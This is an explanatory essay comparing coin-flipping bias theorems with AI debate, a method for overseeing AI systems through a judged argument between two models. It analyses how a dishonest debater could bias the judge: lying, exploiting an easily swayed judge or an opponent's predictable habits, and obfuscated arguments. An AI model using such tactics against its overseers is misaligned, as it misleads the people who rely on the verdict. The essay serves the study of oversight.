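# Why bias bounds from coin flipping may not transfer to AI debate

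## Coin-flipping protocols and AI debates: the two settings

Collective coin flipping is a problem in theoretical computer science in which several participants who do not trust one another have to agree on a random bit, a 0 or a 1, even though some may cheat. AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work is too complicated for a person to check directly. Two systems argue against each other, and a judge, usually a human, decides which is right.

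Research on coin-flipping protocols and research on AI debate developed separately, but both have to deal with dishonest participants. For many kinds of coin-flipping protocol, researchers have proved how many cheaters it takes to control the result and how little a smaller number can achieve. Debate needs similar bounds, because whoever relies on the verdict usually has no other way to check it. There seems to be no published theorem that establishes whether the limits on biasing a shared coin also limit how far a dishonest AI can bias a debate. That depends on whether the assumptions behind the coin-flipping bounds hold in a debate, and checking them requires a fairly exact description of both settings.

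### A coin that nobody tosses alone

Suppose five people on a conference call want to settle something by tossing a coin. None of them will let another toss it alone, since that person could lie about the result. So each tosses a coin privately and announces 0 or 1, and the majority wins. If all five are honest, each result has probability 1/2.

Suppose one of the five is a cheat who wants a 1 and waits until the other four have spoken. Four honest bits can fall in 16 equally likely ways. In five of them, at least three bits are 1, so the result is 1 whatever the cheat does. In another five, at least three bits are 0, so the result is 0. In the remaining six, the honest bits split two against two, and the cheat's bit decides the result. The cheat therefore gets a 1 in 11 cases out of 16, about 69% of the time. Nobody on the call can prove the cheating, because the rules allow anyone to announce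 a 1.

The *influence* of a participant is the probability, over the random moves of the others, that this participant can still decide the outcome. For the cheat here, it is 6/16. The *bias* is how far dishonest play moves the probability of an outcome from its value under honest play. Here the cheat raises the probability of a 1 from 8/16 to 11/16, a bias of 3/16. Both definitions extend to a *coalition*, the set of participants controlled by one adversary. A coalition of two that wants a 1 sees three honest bits and fails only if all three are 0, so it succeeds with probability 7/8. A coalition of three is a majority by itself and always succeeds.

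How much a cheat can influence the coin depends heavily on the *outcome function*, the rule that turns the complete record of messages into a result. The five could have agreed that the coin shows 1 whenever the number of announced 1s is odd. With honest participants, this rule gives a perfectly fair coin, just as a majority vote does. But as Dodis (2006) points out in *Fault-Tolerant Leader Election and Collective Coin-Flipping in the Full Information Model*, whoever speaks last then controls the result completely, however many participants are honest. A single cheat has less influence over a majority vote.

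The general version of the conference call is the *full-information model*, in which every message is public and the dishonest participants have unlimited computing power. *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection* (Chattopadhyay, Ringach and colleagues, 2025) describes how a protocol runs in this model. All participants agree on the rules beforehand, and the adversary picks a fixed coalition before the protocol starts. In each round, every honest participant broadcasts a fixed number of random bits, and the adversary reads them all before choosing the bits that the coalition will send. After the last round, the outcome function gives the result.

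The theory lets the coalition speak last in each round because a real network does not guarantee the order in which messages arrive within a round, so the theory assumes the worst order. It also assumes the worst case for computing power, which is that the adversary has an unlimited amount. Participants therefore cannot remove the advantage of speaking last by sending their bits encrypted and opening them later, because the adversary can break any encryption.

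Extra rounds can help the honest side. A common design uses the early rounds to elect a leader, who then tosses a coin for everyone. If the leader is honest, the coin is fair, so the problem is to keep the coalition from getting one of its members elected. Designers want high *resilience*, meaning that the bias stays small even against a large coalition. In much of the older work, a bias counts as small if neither result becomes nearly certain, while researchers on pseudorandomness usually want a coin close to fair.

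The model goes back to Ben-Or and Linial (1985), who looked for voting schemes that stay relatively immune to "unfair players" in *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*. The Banzhaf values in the title are a game-theory measure of a voter's power. They chose coin flipping as their test case because it is simple and because algorithms for networks of computers often need a shared random bit. Some of the schemes they proposed withstand unfair players significantly better than majority voting does. More recently, Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani (2026), in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions*, settled a question from 2004 about protocols with a single round and messages of any length.

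### An argument in front of a judge

AI debate is much newer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on tasks where people cannot tell good work from bad. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to some limit, and then a judge picks a winner. Over many games, each debater learns to maximize its chance of winning.

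"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that Bali is out because the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The judge had not thought of that and now leans towards Alice. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

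Neither debater in this exchange lists everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. The full case for the right answer is a huge tree of points and replies, and the debate follows one path down it. If both debaters choose their points well, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Amodei and Irving compare the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses who know far more than the jurors in OpenAI's post announcing the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018).

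Debate rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges but not others. Their debaters can choose their answers freely, and both can give the same one.

Theorists mostly study a stricter version. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) models a debate over a yes-or-no question. One debater always argues for yes and the other for no, and they alternate for a number of rounds that everyone knows in advance. Exactly one of them is defending the truth, and the judge does not know which. A protocol is correct if the honest debater can force the right verdict against any strategy of the opponent. If the right answer is yes and the "no" side opens, the "yes" side must have a reply to every possible opening message, another to every message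 the "no" side could send next, and so on, so that the judge decides for yes after the last round.

This guarantee has two parts. Suppose Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. *Completeness* means that if the claim is true, Alice can successfully defend it whatever Bob does. *Soundness* means that if the claim is false, Bob can defeat it with very high probability whatever Alice does. A useful protocol needs both, since a judge could achieve perfect completeness just by accepting every claim, or perfect soundness just by rejecting every claim.

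### Breaking a claim into pieces

Irving and colleagues describe a debate about counting prime numbers that shows how a judge could rule on something too large to check. The mechanism works the same way with small numbers. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. Suppose Alice claims there are 169. Bob objects, and Alice has to say how many lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 95 up to 500 and 73 above it. Alice's two figures must add up to 169, so at least one is false, and Bob, who knows the true counts, points to it. Alice then has to split that half in the same way.

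After at most ten such steps, the dispute is about a single number. For example, Alice may now be committed to saying that 871 is prime. The judge can check that 871 is 13 times 67, so Alice loses. The judge could never have counted all the primes unaided, but has needed only a few additions and one test to settle the dispute. If Alice had said 168 at the start, she could have given true figures at every step, and Bob would have had no false figure to point to.

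A structure like this is called a *decomposition tree*. A claim splits repeatedly into subclaims until each is simple enough for the judge to decide directly, and these final subclaims are the *leaves*. The example about prime numbers has 1,000 leaves, one for each number, and the debate ends at just one of them.

Every split also needs an *aggregator*, the rule that computes the truth value of a claim from the truth values of its subclaims. For the primes, the rule is AND, because the total is right if the counts for the lower and upper halves are both right. Other claims need looser rules. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that has written a social science paper and must defend one of its statistical assumptions. The judge would accept the assumption if most of the correct papers in the field support it. Each subclaim is that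 a particular published paper is correct and supports the assumption, and the aggregator is a majority vote. The claim can therefore hold even if a few subclaims are false, which AND would not allow.

Li and colleagues require that everyone agree on the aggregator at the start and that a human can easily verify that a split is valid. They represent human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers any question with yes or no without revealing how it reached the answer. Papers in this literature often call the judge the verifier.

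### The two settings side by side

Coin flipping and AI debate have enough in common that someone might want to carry results from the first to the second. Both are protocols with several rounds, at least one dishonest party, rules agreed in advance, and a way to turn the record of messages into a result. The earliest theory of debate gave the debaters unlimited computing power, as the full-information model does for the coalition. Majority voting also appears in both settings, though it combines random bits in coin flipping and true or false statements in debate.

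The notion of bias also applies to debate. If the debaters play honestly, the judge should accept a false claim with probability close to zero. The bias is the amount by which a dishonest debater can raise that probability, in the same sense as the 3/16 that one cheat gained on the conference call. A theorem that capped this bias would be useful. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists finding out how to bound the error of such supervision methods among its aims. Coin-flipping researchers have been proving bounds on dishonest play since the 1980s.

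Still, the family resemblance may be weaker than it looks. The ancestry that Li and colleagues trace for debate runs through a model of computation from 1981 with alternating moves and through proof systems with competing provers, which is a different branch of the theory. Set against each other point by point, the two settings look like this:

| | Coin-flipping protocol | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
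| Goal | A random bit close to fair; neither value is the correct one | The correct answer to a question |
| Who counts as honest | Everyone outside a coalition of limited size | In the proofs, the debater defending the truth; in training, neither debater for certain |
| How honest participants choose their moves | At random, by tossing private coins | Deliberately, as the best available reply to the opponent |
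| What decides the outcome | A fixed outcome function, which makes no mistakes | A judge, who may make mistakes |
| What messages the rules allow | A set number of bits in each round | In practice, statements in ordinary language on any point a debater thinks useful |

Three of these differences matter most for whether a bound transfers from coin flipping to debate. Honest debaters choose their moves instead of drawing them at random, as honest coin flippers do. A judge can be wrong about a leaf, which OpenAI listed among the limitations of the method in 2018. Theorists fix the number of rounds, but nobody has listed all the arguments a debater might use. The number of participants also differs, since coin-flipping theorems are mostly about a coalition hidden among many participants, while a debate has only two debaters, so one dishonest debater is half of them.

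## What the coin-flipping bounds prove

Influence and bias are easiest to write as formulas for a protocol with a single round, in which each of n participants announces one bit and f is the outcome function. The lecture notes *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* (2025) define the influence of participant i as

Inf_i(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)],

where x is a string of n independent fair bits.

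Dodis measures a coalition's influence at the point where the honest participants have spoken and the coalition has not. With probability q₁ the result will be 1 whatever the coalition sends, and with probability q₀ it will be 0. With the remaining probability q* the coalition can decide the result, and q* is its influence. A coalition that wants a 1 gets it unless the result is already fixed at 0, so its bias towards 1 is q₁ + q* − p, where p is the probability of a 1 under honest play. The biases towards 1 and towards 0 add up to q*. A single participant who sends a single bit can bias the result equally in either direction, so each bias is half the influence. The cheat on the conference call had an influence of 6/16 and therefore gained 3/16.

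In a majority vote among 101 participants, one participant decides the result only if the other 100 split exactly 50 to 50, which happens with probability about 0.08. A single cheat therefore raises the chance of a 1 from 0.5 to 0.54. Ten cheats who all vote 1 need only 41 more 1s from the 91 honest participants, which happens about 85% of the time. Their influence is about 0.71 and their bias about 0.35. With 21 cheats, the chance of a 1 reaches 99%. The cheats don't need to speak last, because the best move for someone who wants a 1 is always to vote 1.

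The number of 1s among n fair bits typically differs from n/2 by about half of √n. A coalition a few times larger than √n can therefore usually decide which bit is in the majority. In a majority vote among a million participants, about 2,300 cheaters, less than 0.25% of the voters, get the result they want 99% of the time.

### Resilience theorems and attack theorems

In coin flipping, a *resilience theorem* proves that no dishonest coalition of a given size can bias the result of a particular protocol much, whatever its strategy. An *attack theorem* proves that every protocol of a given kind has at least one coalition, of at most a certain size, that can nearly force a result. Someone who wants to limit a dishonest debater needs a resilience theorem. Attack theorems are useful mainly for ruling out designs that cannot work.

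An attack theorem shows that some coalition of the stated size can bias the coin, not that every coalition of that size can. For example, if the coin is the first participant's bit, that participant controls it alone, and all the others together have no influence. The theorems let the adversary choose its members, so it can pick the participants who have influence.

### One round, one bit each

Majority voting among n participants gives each an influence of about 0.8/√n. Ben-Or and Linial found a function that lowers this to at most a constant times log n/n. It divides the participants into blocks of about log₂ n people, and the coin is 1 if at least one block announces only 1s. They conjectured that no reasonably balanced function could improve on this by more than a constant factor. Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved this in 1988, showing that every such function gives some participant an influence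 of at least a positive constant times log n/n.

That theorem concerns one participant, but the adversary can apply it repeatedly, as Dodis describes. The adversary takes over the most influential participant, which leaves a new function on the other n − 1. In the new function, every case that this participant could have decided counts as a success for the adversary. The theorem applies again, so the adversary can find another influential participant and repeat the step. Each step multiplies the remaining chance of failure by about 1 − c·log n/n, for some constant c. After on the order of n/log n steps, the coalition gets the outcome it wants 99% of the time. Therefore, no one-round, one-bit protocol can be safe against every coalition of that size.

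Ajtai and Linial (1993), in *The influence of large coalitions*, proved that some function withstands every coalition of up to the order of n/log² n participants. They pick n random ways of dividing the participants into blocks of slightly under log n, and a random target string for each division. A division succeeds if the announced bits in at least one of its blocks match the target exactly, and the coin is 1 if all n divisions succeed. The block length is chosen so that each division fails with probability of about 0.69/n, which means all n succeed about half the time. A coalition can rarely affect the result, because most divisions contain many blocks with no coalition members, and a match in any one of those blocks makes the division succeed whatever the coalition announces.

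With a trillion participants, and ignoring constants, about a million cheaters can successfully attack a majority vote. Ajtai and Linial's function withstands about 630 million. Kahn, Kalai and Linial's theorem guarantees that about 25 billion can attack successfully. Nobody has closed the gap between the last two figures.

### More rounds

Extra rounds help the honest side because the coalition has to vote in the current round without seeing the honest votes of later ones (Filmus, Hatami and colleagues, 2019, *Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions*). The clearest example is Feige's 1999 Lightest Bin protocol. Each participant picks one of two bins, the honest ones at random, and those in the bin with fewer people stay in the running to be leader. Suppose 200 of 1,000 participants are dishonest. The 800 honest ones split roughly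 400 to 400. If all 200 dishonest participants pick the same bin, it holds about 600 people and everyone in it is eliminated. The best they can do is split evenly, which leaves them with about 100 of the 500 survivors, still a fifth. The process repeats until only a few people are left, and one of them becomes the leader who tosses the coin.

Researchers have used this and other methods to build protocols that withstand any fixed share of cheaters below one half. These protocols need more rounds, longer messages or both, and attack theorems show how much of that increase is unavoidable. Russell, Saks and Zuckerman proved the first general attack theorem for several rounds, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues strengthened it in 2025. They showed that in any k-round protocol where each of n participants sends one bit per round, a coalition on the order of n/log⁽ᵏ⁾ n can force some outcome with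 probability 0.99, where log⁽ᵏ⁾ is the logarithm applied k times. The earlier theorem required a larger coalition, with log⁽²ᵏ⁻¹⁾ n in the denominator, which for two rounds means three logarithms instead of two.

The notation log⁽ᵏ⁾ n stands for the *iterated logarithm*, the result of taking the logarithm k times in a row. For n equal to a million, the first logarithm is about 20, the second about 4.3 and the third about 2.1. If the constants were 1, the theorem would give an attack by a twentieth of the participants in a one-round protocol, by almost a quarter with two rounds, and by almost half with three. A related function, log* n, is the number of logarithms needed to bring n down to 1 or less. It grows so slowly that it equals 5 for every number from 65,537 up to 2 to the power of 65,536.

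Attacking a protocol with several rounds is harder than attacking one with a single round because the adversary has to pick the coalition before the protocol starts. In a two-round protocol, the first-round bits determine which function the second round computes, and each function may be vulnerable to a different coalition. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that a single set of participants, on the order of n/log log n in size, can force the result of nearly all these functions when joined by a very few extra members, who vary with the function. The coalition uses its first-round bits to steer the protocol towards functions whose extra members it already contains. They extend the argument to more rounds by induction.

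A protocol with one bit per round therefore needs at least log* n rounds, minus a constant, to withstand the corruption of even 1% of its participants. The best known protocols use about log* n rounds, but their messages are longer.

These results describe how the size of a controlling coalition grows with the number of participants, n, but they give no usable number for a group of realistic size. The exact theorem covers any outcome that honest play produces with probability at least γ, where γ is below 1/4. Some coalition of at most 10⁷·n/(γ·log⁽ᵏ⁾ n) participants can raise that probability to at least 1 − γ. Forcing an outcome with probability 0.99 means setting γ to 0.01, so the bound becomes a billion times n/log⁽ᵏ⁾ n. That is smaller than n only if log⁽ᵏ⁾ n exceeds a billion. Even for a single round, n would need about 300 million digits. For small groups, a direct calculation like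 the one for 101 voters is far more informative.

### Half of the participants

Saks proved in 1989 that no number of rounds protects against a coalition of half the participants, and the argument works for messages of any length. Divide the participants into two groups, and suppose the first wants a 0 and the second a 1. Change the protocol so that only one person speaks at a time, which can only help the honest side, and reason backwards from the end. If the last speaker belongs to the first group and has a message that produces a 0, the first group can force a 0 from that position. If every possible message produces a 1, the second group gets its 1. The same reasoning applies to each earlier speaker, so from the start of the protocol, one of the groups can force the result it wants whatever the other does.

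If the groups are equal in size, one of them is a coalition of half the participants with complete control over the coin. The theorem does not let the adversary choose which half that is or which result it can force. In a debate with two participants, half is a single participant.

Boppana and Narayanan proved that for any fixed share of cheats below 50%, some protocol prevents either result from becoming nearly certain. This guarantee is weak, but stronger ones are possible against small coalitions. According to Dodis, some protocols keep the bias roughly proportional to the coalition's share of the participants, and no protocol can do better.

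Another theorem, by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Linial, covers outcomes that are rare under honest play. If an outcome has probability p when all n participants are honest, then for every size b, some coalition of b participants can raise that probability to at least p^(1−b/n). For half the participants, this bound is the square root of p, so some coalition of that size can raise a 1 in 10,000 chance to at least 1 in 100. Unlike most of the bounds above, this one has no hidden constant and holds for any number of participants, including two.

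### Corruption during the protocol

So far the adversary has had to pick its coalition before the protocol starts. An *adaptive* adversary can decide whom to corrupt as the messages come in. Such an adversary defeats every protocol that elects a leader, since it can let the election finish and then corrupt the winner.

Majority voting does comparatively well against an adaptive adversary. *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary* (2025) proves that one round of it gives a network of n computers a usable common coin even when the adversary controls up to √n/2 of them. Ben-Or and Linial conjectured that no protocol could withstand many more than √n adaptive corruptions. *A Lower Bound for Adaptively-Secure Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols* (Kalai, Komargodski and Raz, 2018) proved this for protocols in which each participant sends one message, of any length. *A Tight Lower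 Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip* (Haitner and Karidi-Heller, 2020) proved it for any number of rounds, showing that an adversary can almost always force one of the two results if it corrupts about √n participants, times some power of log n.

The result an adversary can force may not be the one it wants. Haitner and Karidi-Heller give an example in which each of n participants announces 0 with probability 1/n and otherwise announces 1, and the coin is 1 only if everyone announces 1. If everyone plays honestly, the coin is 1 about 37% of the time. One corrupted participant can force a 0 by announcing 0. But an adversary that wants a 1 and corrupts half the participants gets it only about 61% of the time, because any of the honest participants may announce 0.

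### Two parties with cryptography

All of these theorems assume an adversary who can break any encryption. Cleve dropped that assumption in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (1986) and proved that when two parties with ordinary computing power toss a coin over r rounds, one of them can still bias the other's result by an amount of the order of 1/r, whatever cryptography they use. The cheating party follows the rules except that it sometimes quits early.

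A cheating party can bias the coin by quitting because the honest party must still output a bit. Beimel, Haitner and colleagues (2021) stress in *Tighter Bounds on Multi-Party Coin Flipping via Augmented Weak Martingales* that the honest party may not abandon the game even if it detects cheating. Each party therefore keeps a backup bit ready in case the other quits.

Beimel and colleagues also describe a stronger attack for a party with unlimited computing power, which shows how a party can gain by quitting. The chance that the coin will be 1 starts at 1/2 and ends at either 0 or 1. So, with at least constant probability, one of the r messages makes that chance jump by an amount on the order of 1/√r. If the jump would be unwelcome to the party about to send that message, the party can tell this in advance and quits, leaving the other party with a backup bit from before the jump. With 100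 rounds, and ignoring constants, this attack gains about 10 percentage points, compared with 1 for Cleve's.

Moran, Naor and Segev later found a two-party protocol that keeps the bias down to the order of 1/r, where r is the number of rounds, so Cleve's bound cannot be improved. Without cryptography, one of the two parties can dictate a result, but cryptography can limit that party's gain to perhaps one percentage point in a protocol of 100 rounds.

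### What each theorem assumes

The theorems differ in the protocols they cover and in the adversary they allow:

| Theorem | Protocols covered | Adversary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn, Kalai and Linial | One round, one bit each | Picks the coalition beforehand | Attack by the order of n/log n |
| Ajtai and Linial | One particular function with one round and one bit each | Picks the coalition beforehand | Resilience to the order of n/log² n |
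| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | k rounds, one bit per round | Picks the coalition beforehand | Attack by the order of n/log⁽ᵏ⁾ n |
| Saks | Any number of rounds, messages of any length | Picks the coalition beforehand | Attack by n/2 |
| Haitner and Karidi-Heller | Any number of rounds, messages of any length | Corrupts participants as the protocol runs | Attack by about √n |
| Cleve | Two parties, r rounds, cryptography allowed | One party with ordinary computing power, which may quit | Bias of the order of 1/r |

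The bounds also share some assumptions. Honest participants follow a prescribed random procedure, everyone knows the number of rounds in advance, and a fixed rule turns the messages into a coin without error. Following one attack proof from start to finish shows how much the proof depends on these assumptions.

### An attack proof, step by step

Kalai and colleagues give a short proof for the simplest adaptive case, in which n participants speak one after another and each sends one random bit. Let v be the probability, at any moment, that the coin will come out 1 if all the remaining participants are honest. v starts at 1/2 and is either 0 or 1 after the last message.

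Before each participant speaks, the adversary works out how the next bit would change v. One value of the bit raises v by some amount d. The other lowers it by the same amount, because the two are equally likely and must average to the current v. If d is at least a threshold ε, the adversary corrupts the participant and sends the bit that raises v. If d is smaller, it does not corrupt the participant.

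The final value of v is then 1/2, plus the adversary's total gain, plus the sum of the honest steps. Each honest step is smaller than ε and equally likely to go up or down. Azuma's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, bounds the probability that the sum of such steps is far from zero. Kalai and colleagues choose ε smaller than 1/√n by a factor of log² n, which makes the chance of failure negligible. With the simpler choice ε = 1/(5√n), the inequality gives a probability of at most exp(−25/8), or about 4%, that the honest steps add up to −1/2 or less.

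In the other 96% of cases, the final v is greater than 0. It can only be 0 or 1, so it is 1 and the adversary has won. The adversary's gains then total less than 1, and each corruption gained at least ε, so the adversary made fewer than 5√n corruptions. With a million participants, that is fewer than 5,000.

The adversary needs the *fixed outcome function* to compute v. It follows every possible continuation to its end and looks up the result, which requires a known rule that always gives the same result for the same record. The last step also relies on v ending at exactly 0 or 1.

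When a participant sends only one fair bit, the adversary's possible gain and possible loss from that bit are equal, so if the gain is small, it is safe to leave the participant alone. With longer messages, a small possible gain can come with a large possible loss. In Haitner and Karidi-Heller's example, where a single 0 settles the coin, each participant needs about log n fair bits to draw an event as rare as 1/n. Making the first participant announce a 1 raises v by only about 0.37/n, but if that participant is left honest and announces a 0, v drops to zero. Kalai and colleagues' proof for long messages is much more complicated and guarantees only one of the two results.

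*Random honest moves* make the honest steps cancel out. An attack can exist even if the bits are biased, since Filmus and colleagues proved a one-round attack theorem for independently drawn bits with any probabilities, though it needs a slightly larger coalition. But honest participants must draw their bits at random. One who was free to choose could work out d just as the adversary does and send the bit that lowers v. The honest steps would then all point the same way, and Azuma's inequality would no longer apply.

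## Honest moves that are chosen, not random

An honest debater can choose the move that hurts the other side most, which an honest coin flipper is not allowed to do. By the standards of coin flipping, though, a debate looks hopeless, because one dishonest debater is half of the participants, and by Saks's theorem no coin-flipping protocol in the full-information model withstands every coalition of that size. *Quantum And Relativistic Protocols For Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2009) treats the two-party case, tossing a coin by exchanging public messages, as a finite game in which each player knows every earlier move. One player can therefore always win, so the bias reaches 1/2, the largest possible value.

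A debate is also a game of this kind if its moves are public and its judge is deterministic, always giving the same verdict on the same record. One of the two debaters can therefore force the verdict. In coin flipping this is a failure, because a result that one participant can dictate isn't random. A debate's verdict isn't meant to be random, so the debate still works if the debater who can force the verdict is always the one defending the truth.

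### One side can always force the verdict

Take a debate of k rounds over a yes-or-no question. In each round the "no" side sends a message α and the "yes" side replies with a message β. The judge V then returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. With ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is", the "yes" side can force its verdict if

∀α₁ ∃β₁ … ∀αₖ ∃βₖ: V = 1.

In words, whatever the "no" side sends, the "yes" side has a winning reply. To negate a statement of this form, one swaps every ∀ with ∃ and negates the condition at the end:

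∃α₁ ∀β₁ … ∃αₖ ∀βₖ: V = 0.

This second line states that the "no" side can force its own verdict. Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so exactly one side can force its own verdict. "Debate is efficient with your time" (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) uses this swap to show that its conditions for true and false claims fit together for any deterministic judge.

The argument holds only when moves are public. If two players each write down a bit in secret, and one wins when the bits match and the other when they differ, neither can force a win. The 2009 work on relativistic protocols uses this exception, since timing constraints can make one party send a message before it has learned the other's.

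A coin-flipping protocol is a single game, so the same participant can force the result every time. In debate, each question is a different game. The "no" side may be able to force the verdict when the question is whether 871 is prime, and the "yes" side when it is whether 877 is. The debate protocol is correct if, on every question, the side that can force the verdict is the one arguing for the right answer.

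The forcing theorem doesn't guarantee this. If the judge says yes to everything, the "yes" side can force every verdict. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) call a debate *truth-promoting* if optimal play by both sides leads only to right answers. They show that a debate can fail this test even if the judge reasons perfectly. In their simplest model, the debaters take turns revealing facts, each may reveal N of them, and the judge updates correctly on each one. If the answer depends on at most N facts, either debater alone can reveal them all, so optimal play leads to the right answer.

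Suppose each debater may reveal ten facts, and the question is whether an odd number of 11 particular statements are true. Each statement is as likely to be true as false, so a judge who knows only ten of them has learned nothing about whether the total is odd. A debater who wants to keep the judge ignorant can spend every turn on irrelevant facts. The opponent can't reveal all 11 alone, so the judge stays at 50%.

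### What a forced verdict can decide

With enough rounds and a suitable judge, the debater who is right can guarantee a win on a very large class of problems. To measure how large, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that must finish in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the question. If the debaters say nothing, this judge can decide only the problems it could solve unaided, which form the class P. If one debater may make a single statement, it can decide the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Each further reply adds another quantifier. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

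*Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) traces the equivalence to Chandra and colleagues in 1981. One half of it is that polynomial memory is enough to work out which side can force the verdict. A debate of 100 yes-or-no moves has about 10³⁰ possible records, but a computer can go through them one at a time, storing only the current record and a few results for each earlier move.

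For the other half, take a program with m bits of memory. It can be in at most 2ᵐ different states, so if it ever accepts its input, it does so within 2ᵐ steps. Alice claims that it accepts, and the debaters keep halving the dispute, as they did with the prime numbers. In each round, Alice names the program's state halfway through the steps in dispute, and Bob picks which half to challenge. After m rounds, a single step is left for the judge to check. For m = 100, the debaters settle a computation of up to about 10³⁰ steps in 100 rounds.

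The theorem lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem, so that the correct side can force the outcome. Nobody has that much control over how a human judge reasons. Irving and colleagues call these complexity results only analogies, and they don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

### Optimal and random opponents compared

In the forcing theorem, both sides play as well as possible, whereas in most coin-flipping theorems only the dishonest coalition does, and the honest participants move at random. We can compare these settings by keeping the judge and the permitted moves fixed and changing only how the honest player moves.

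Alon and Naor (2002), in *Coin-flipping games immune against linear-sized coalitions*, represent a protocol as a tree whose branches are the possible moves. For any position v in the tree, let R(v) be the dishonest player's chance of winning from v against a random opponent, and O(v) the chance against an optimal one. In both cases the dishonest player plays as well as possible. At the end of the game the two are equal, because the judge decides the same record in the same way. Earlier positions follow from later ones:

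| | Random honest player | Optimal honest player |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest player to move | R(v) = the largest R among the next positions | O(v) = the largest O among the next positions |
| Honest player to move | R(v) = the average R of the next positions | O(v) = the smallest O among the next positions |

The smallest of several numbers is never greater than their average, so working backwards from the end of the game gives O(v) ≤ R(v) at every position. This means the opponent does no better against an optimal honest player than against a random one. The inequality also holds if the random player favours some moves over others, if several honest players share the same aim, or if the judge decides some records by tossing a coin.

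A *resilience theorem* therefore carries over. If no strategy wins more than a certain share of the time against random honest play, none can do so against optimal honest play. This sounds like a weak guarantee for a debate. An honest coin already comes up 1 half the time, so a resilience theorem can only cap the probability that dishonest play gets a 1 at some value above one half. With a cap of 54%, for example, the judge could be wrong more than half the time, which would make the verdict useless.

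If the judge is deterministic, the bound is much stronger than it looks. One side can force the verdict, so O at the start is either 0 or 1. Any upper bound on R below 1 means that O must be 0, so a liar who isn't certain to beat a random opponent will always lose to an optimal one.

For two debaters, however, coin-flipping theory provides no such ceiling. A secure coin flip needs a ceiling for each participant, and the forcing theorem shows that at least one of the two has none. A debate needs a ceiling only for the debater who is wrong about the question at hand, but the theorem can't establish whether that debater has one, because coin flipping has no right or wrong side.

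*Attack theorems* don't carry over, because they show that a coalition can do well against random honest play, not against players who choose their moves. Suppose a lie has 100 possible replies and exactly one refutes it. The liar beats a random opponent 99% of the time but never beats an optimal one. If the honest side has to find the one good reply in each of three successive rounds, the liar beats a random opponent 99.9999% of the time and still never beats an optimal one.

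The same thing happens in the debate about prime numbers, where a Bob who knows the true counts always catches Alice. She can arrange her figures so that at each step her count is false for only one half of the range. If Bob picks halves by tossing a coin, he has to guess right about ten times in a row, so he catches her in roughly one debate in a thousand.

*Coin Flipping of Any Constant Bias Implies One-Way Functions* (Berman, Haitner and Tentes, 2015) uses the gap between R and O to study two-party coin flipping. It considers the player who would lose if both sides played optimally. Against an honest party who moves at random, this player's best attack succeeds with probability 1 − α, where α is greater than zero because the honest party might send the optimal messages by chance. In typical examples α is very small, so a player who is certain to lose to an optimal opponent may be almost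 certain to beat a random one.

In larger groups, most of the known attacks fail when honest participants choose their moves. In the majority vote among 101 participants, ten cheats who wanted a 1 got it about 85% of the time because the other 91 voted at random. If those 91 know that 0 is the right answer and vote for it, the ten cheats never succeed, and it would take 51 cheats to win. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' lower bound on the number of rounds doesn't restrict this vote, which withstands every coalition smaller than half using one round and one bit per participant. Saks's limit of one half still applies, because his proof already lets both groups choose their moves.

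### When the comparison fails

The inequality assumes that the optimal honest player may use every move the random one might make. If honesty rules out some of those moves, the smallest value among the rest can be larger than the average over all of them. Suppose a debater has ten possible replies to a lie. Four are true but too dull to persuade the judge, and six are persuasive exaggerations. A debater who picks at random wins 60% of the time, while one who sticks to the truth always loses.

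The formal theory avoids this problem because it requires very little of an honest debater. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' model, messages can be arbitrary strings, and the honest prover is the one arguing for the right answer. Any further rule about what the messages should contain has to come from the judge. Kovařík and Carey do restrict their debaters to true statements, because lying is a bad move anyway if the opponent can point out a lie and the judge can test and penalize it. The easily swayed judge in the example does not meet that condition.

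The other assumption is that the honest player is optimal. Small lapses do limited damage. If Bob picks the right half of the range 99% of the time at each of ten steps, he still catches Alice in about 90% of debates. Predictable lapses are worse. A debater with one habitual reply to a certain kind of argument may lose every time to a liar who knows the habit, while a random debater would sometimes find the refutation. In that case R is smaller than the liar's true chance of winning, so a ceiling on R doesn't limit that chance.

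Irving and colleagues admit that no practical system will play optimally. They hope that near-optimal debaters would still try to be honest, even if they sometimes missed an argument, but they describe the case for this as far from solid. They also want the debaters to be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Even equal strength isn't enough against an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate.

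An experiment in "AI safety via debate" comes close to measuring the value of choosing moves. The judge, a neural network, identified handwritten digits correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. Irving and colleagues then had an honest player and a liar take turns revealing the six pixels, with a search algorithm finding near-optimal moves for both. Any wrong guess among the ten digits counted as a win for the liar. The honest player still won 74.4% of the time, so its three pixels more than offset the liar's three.

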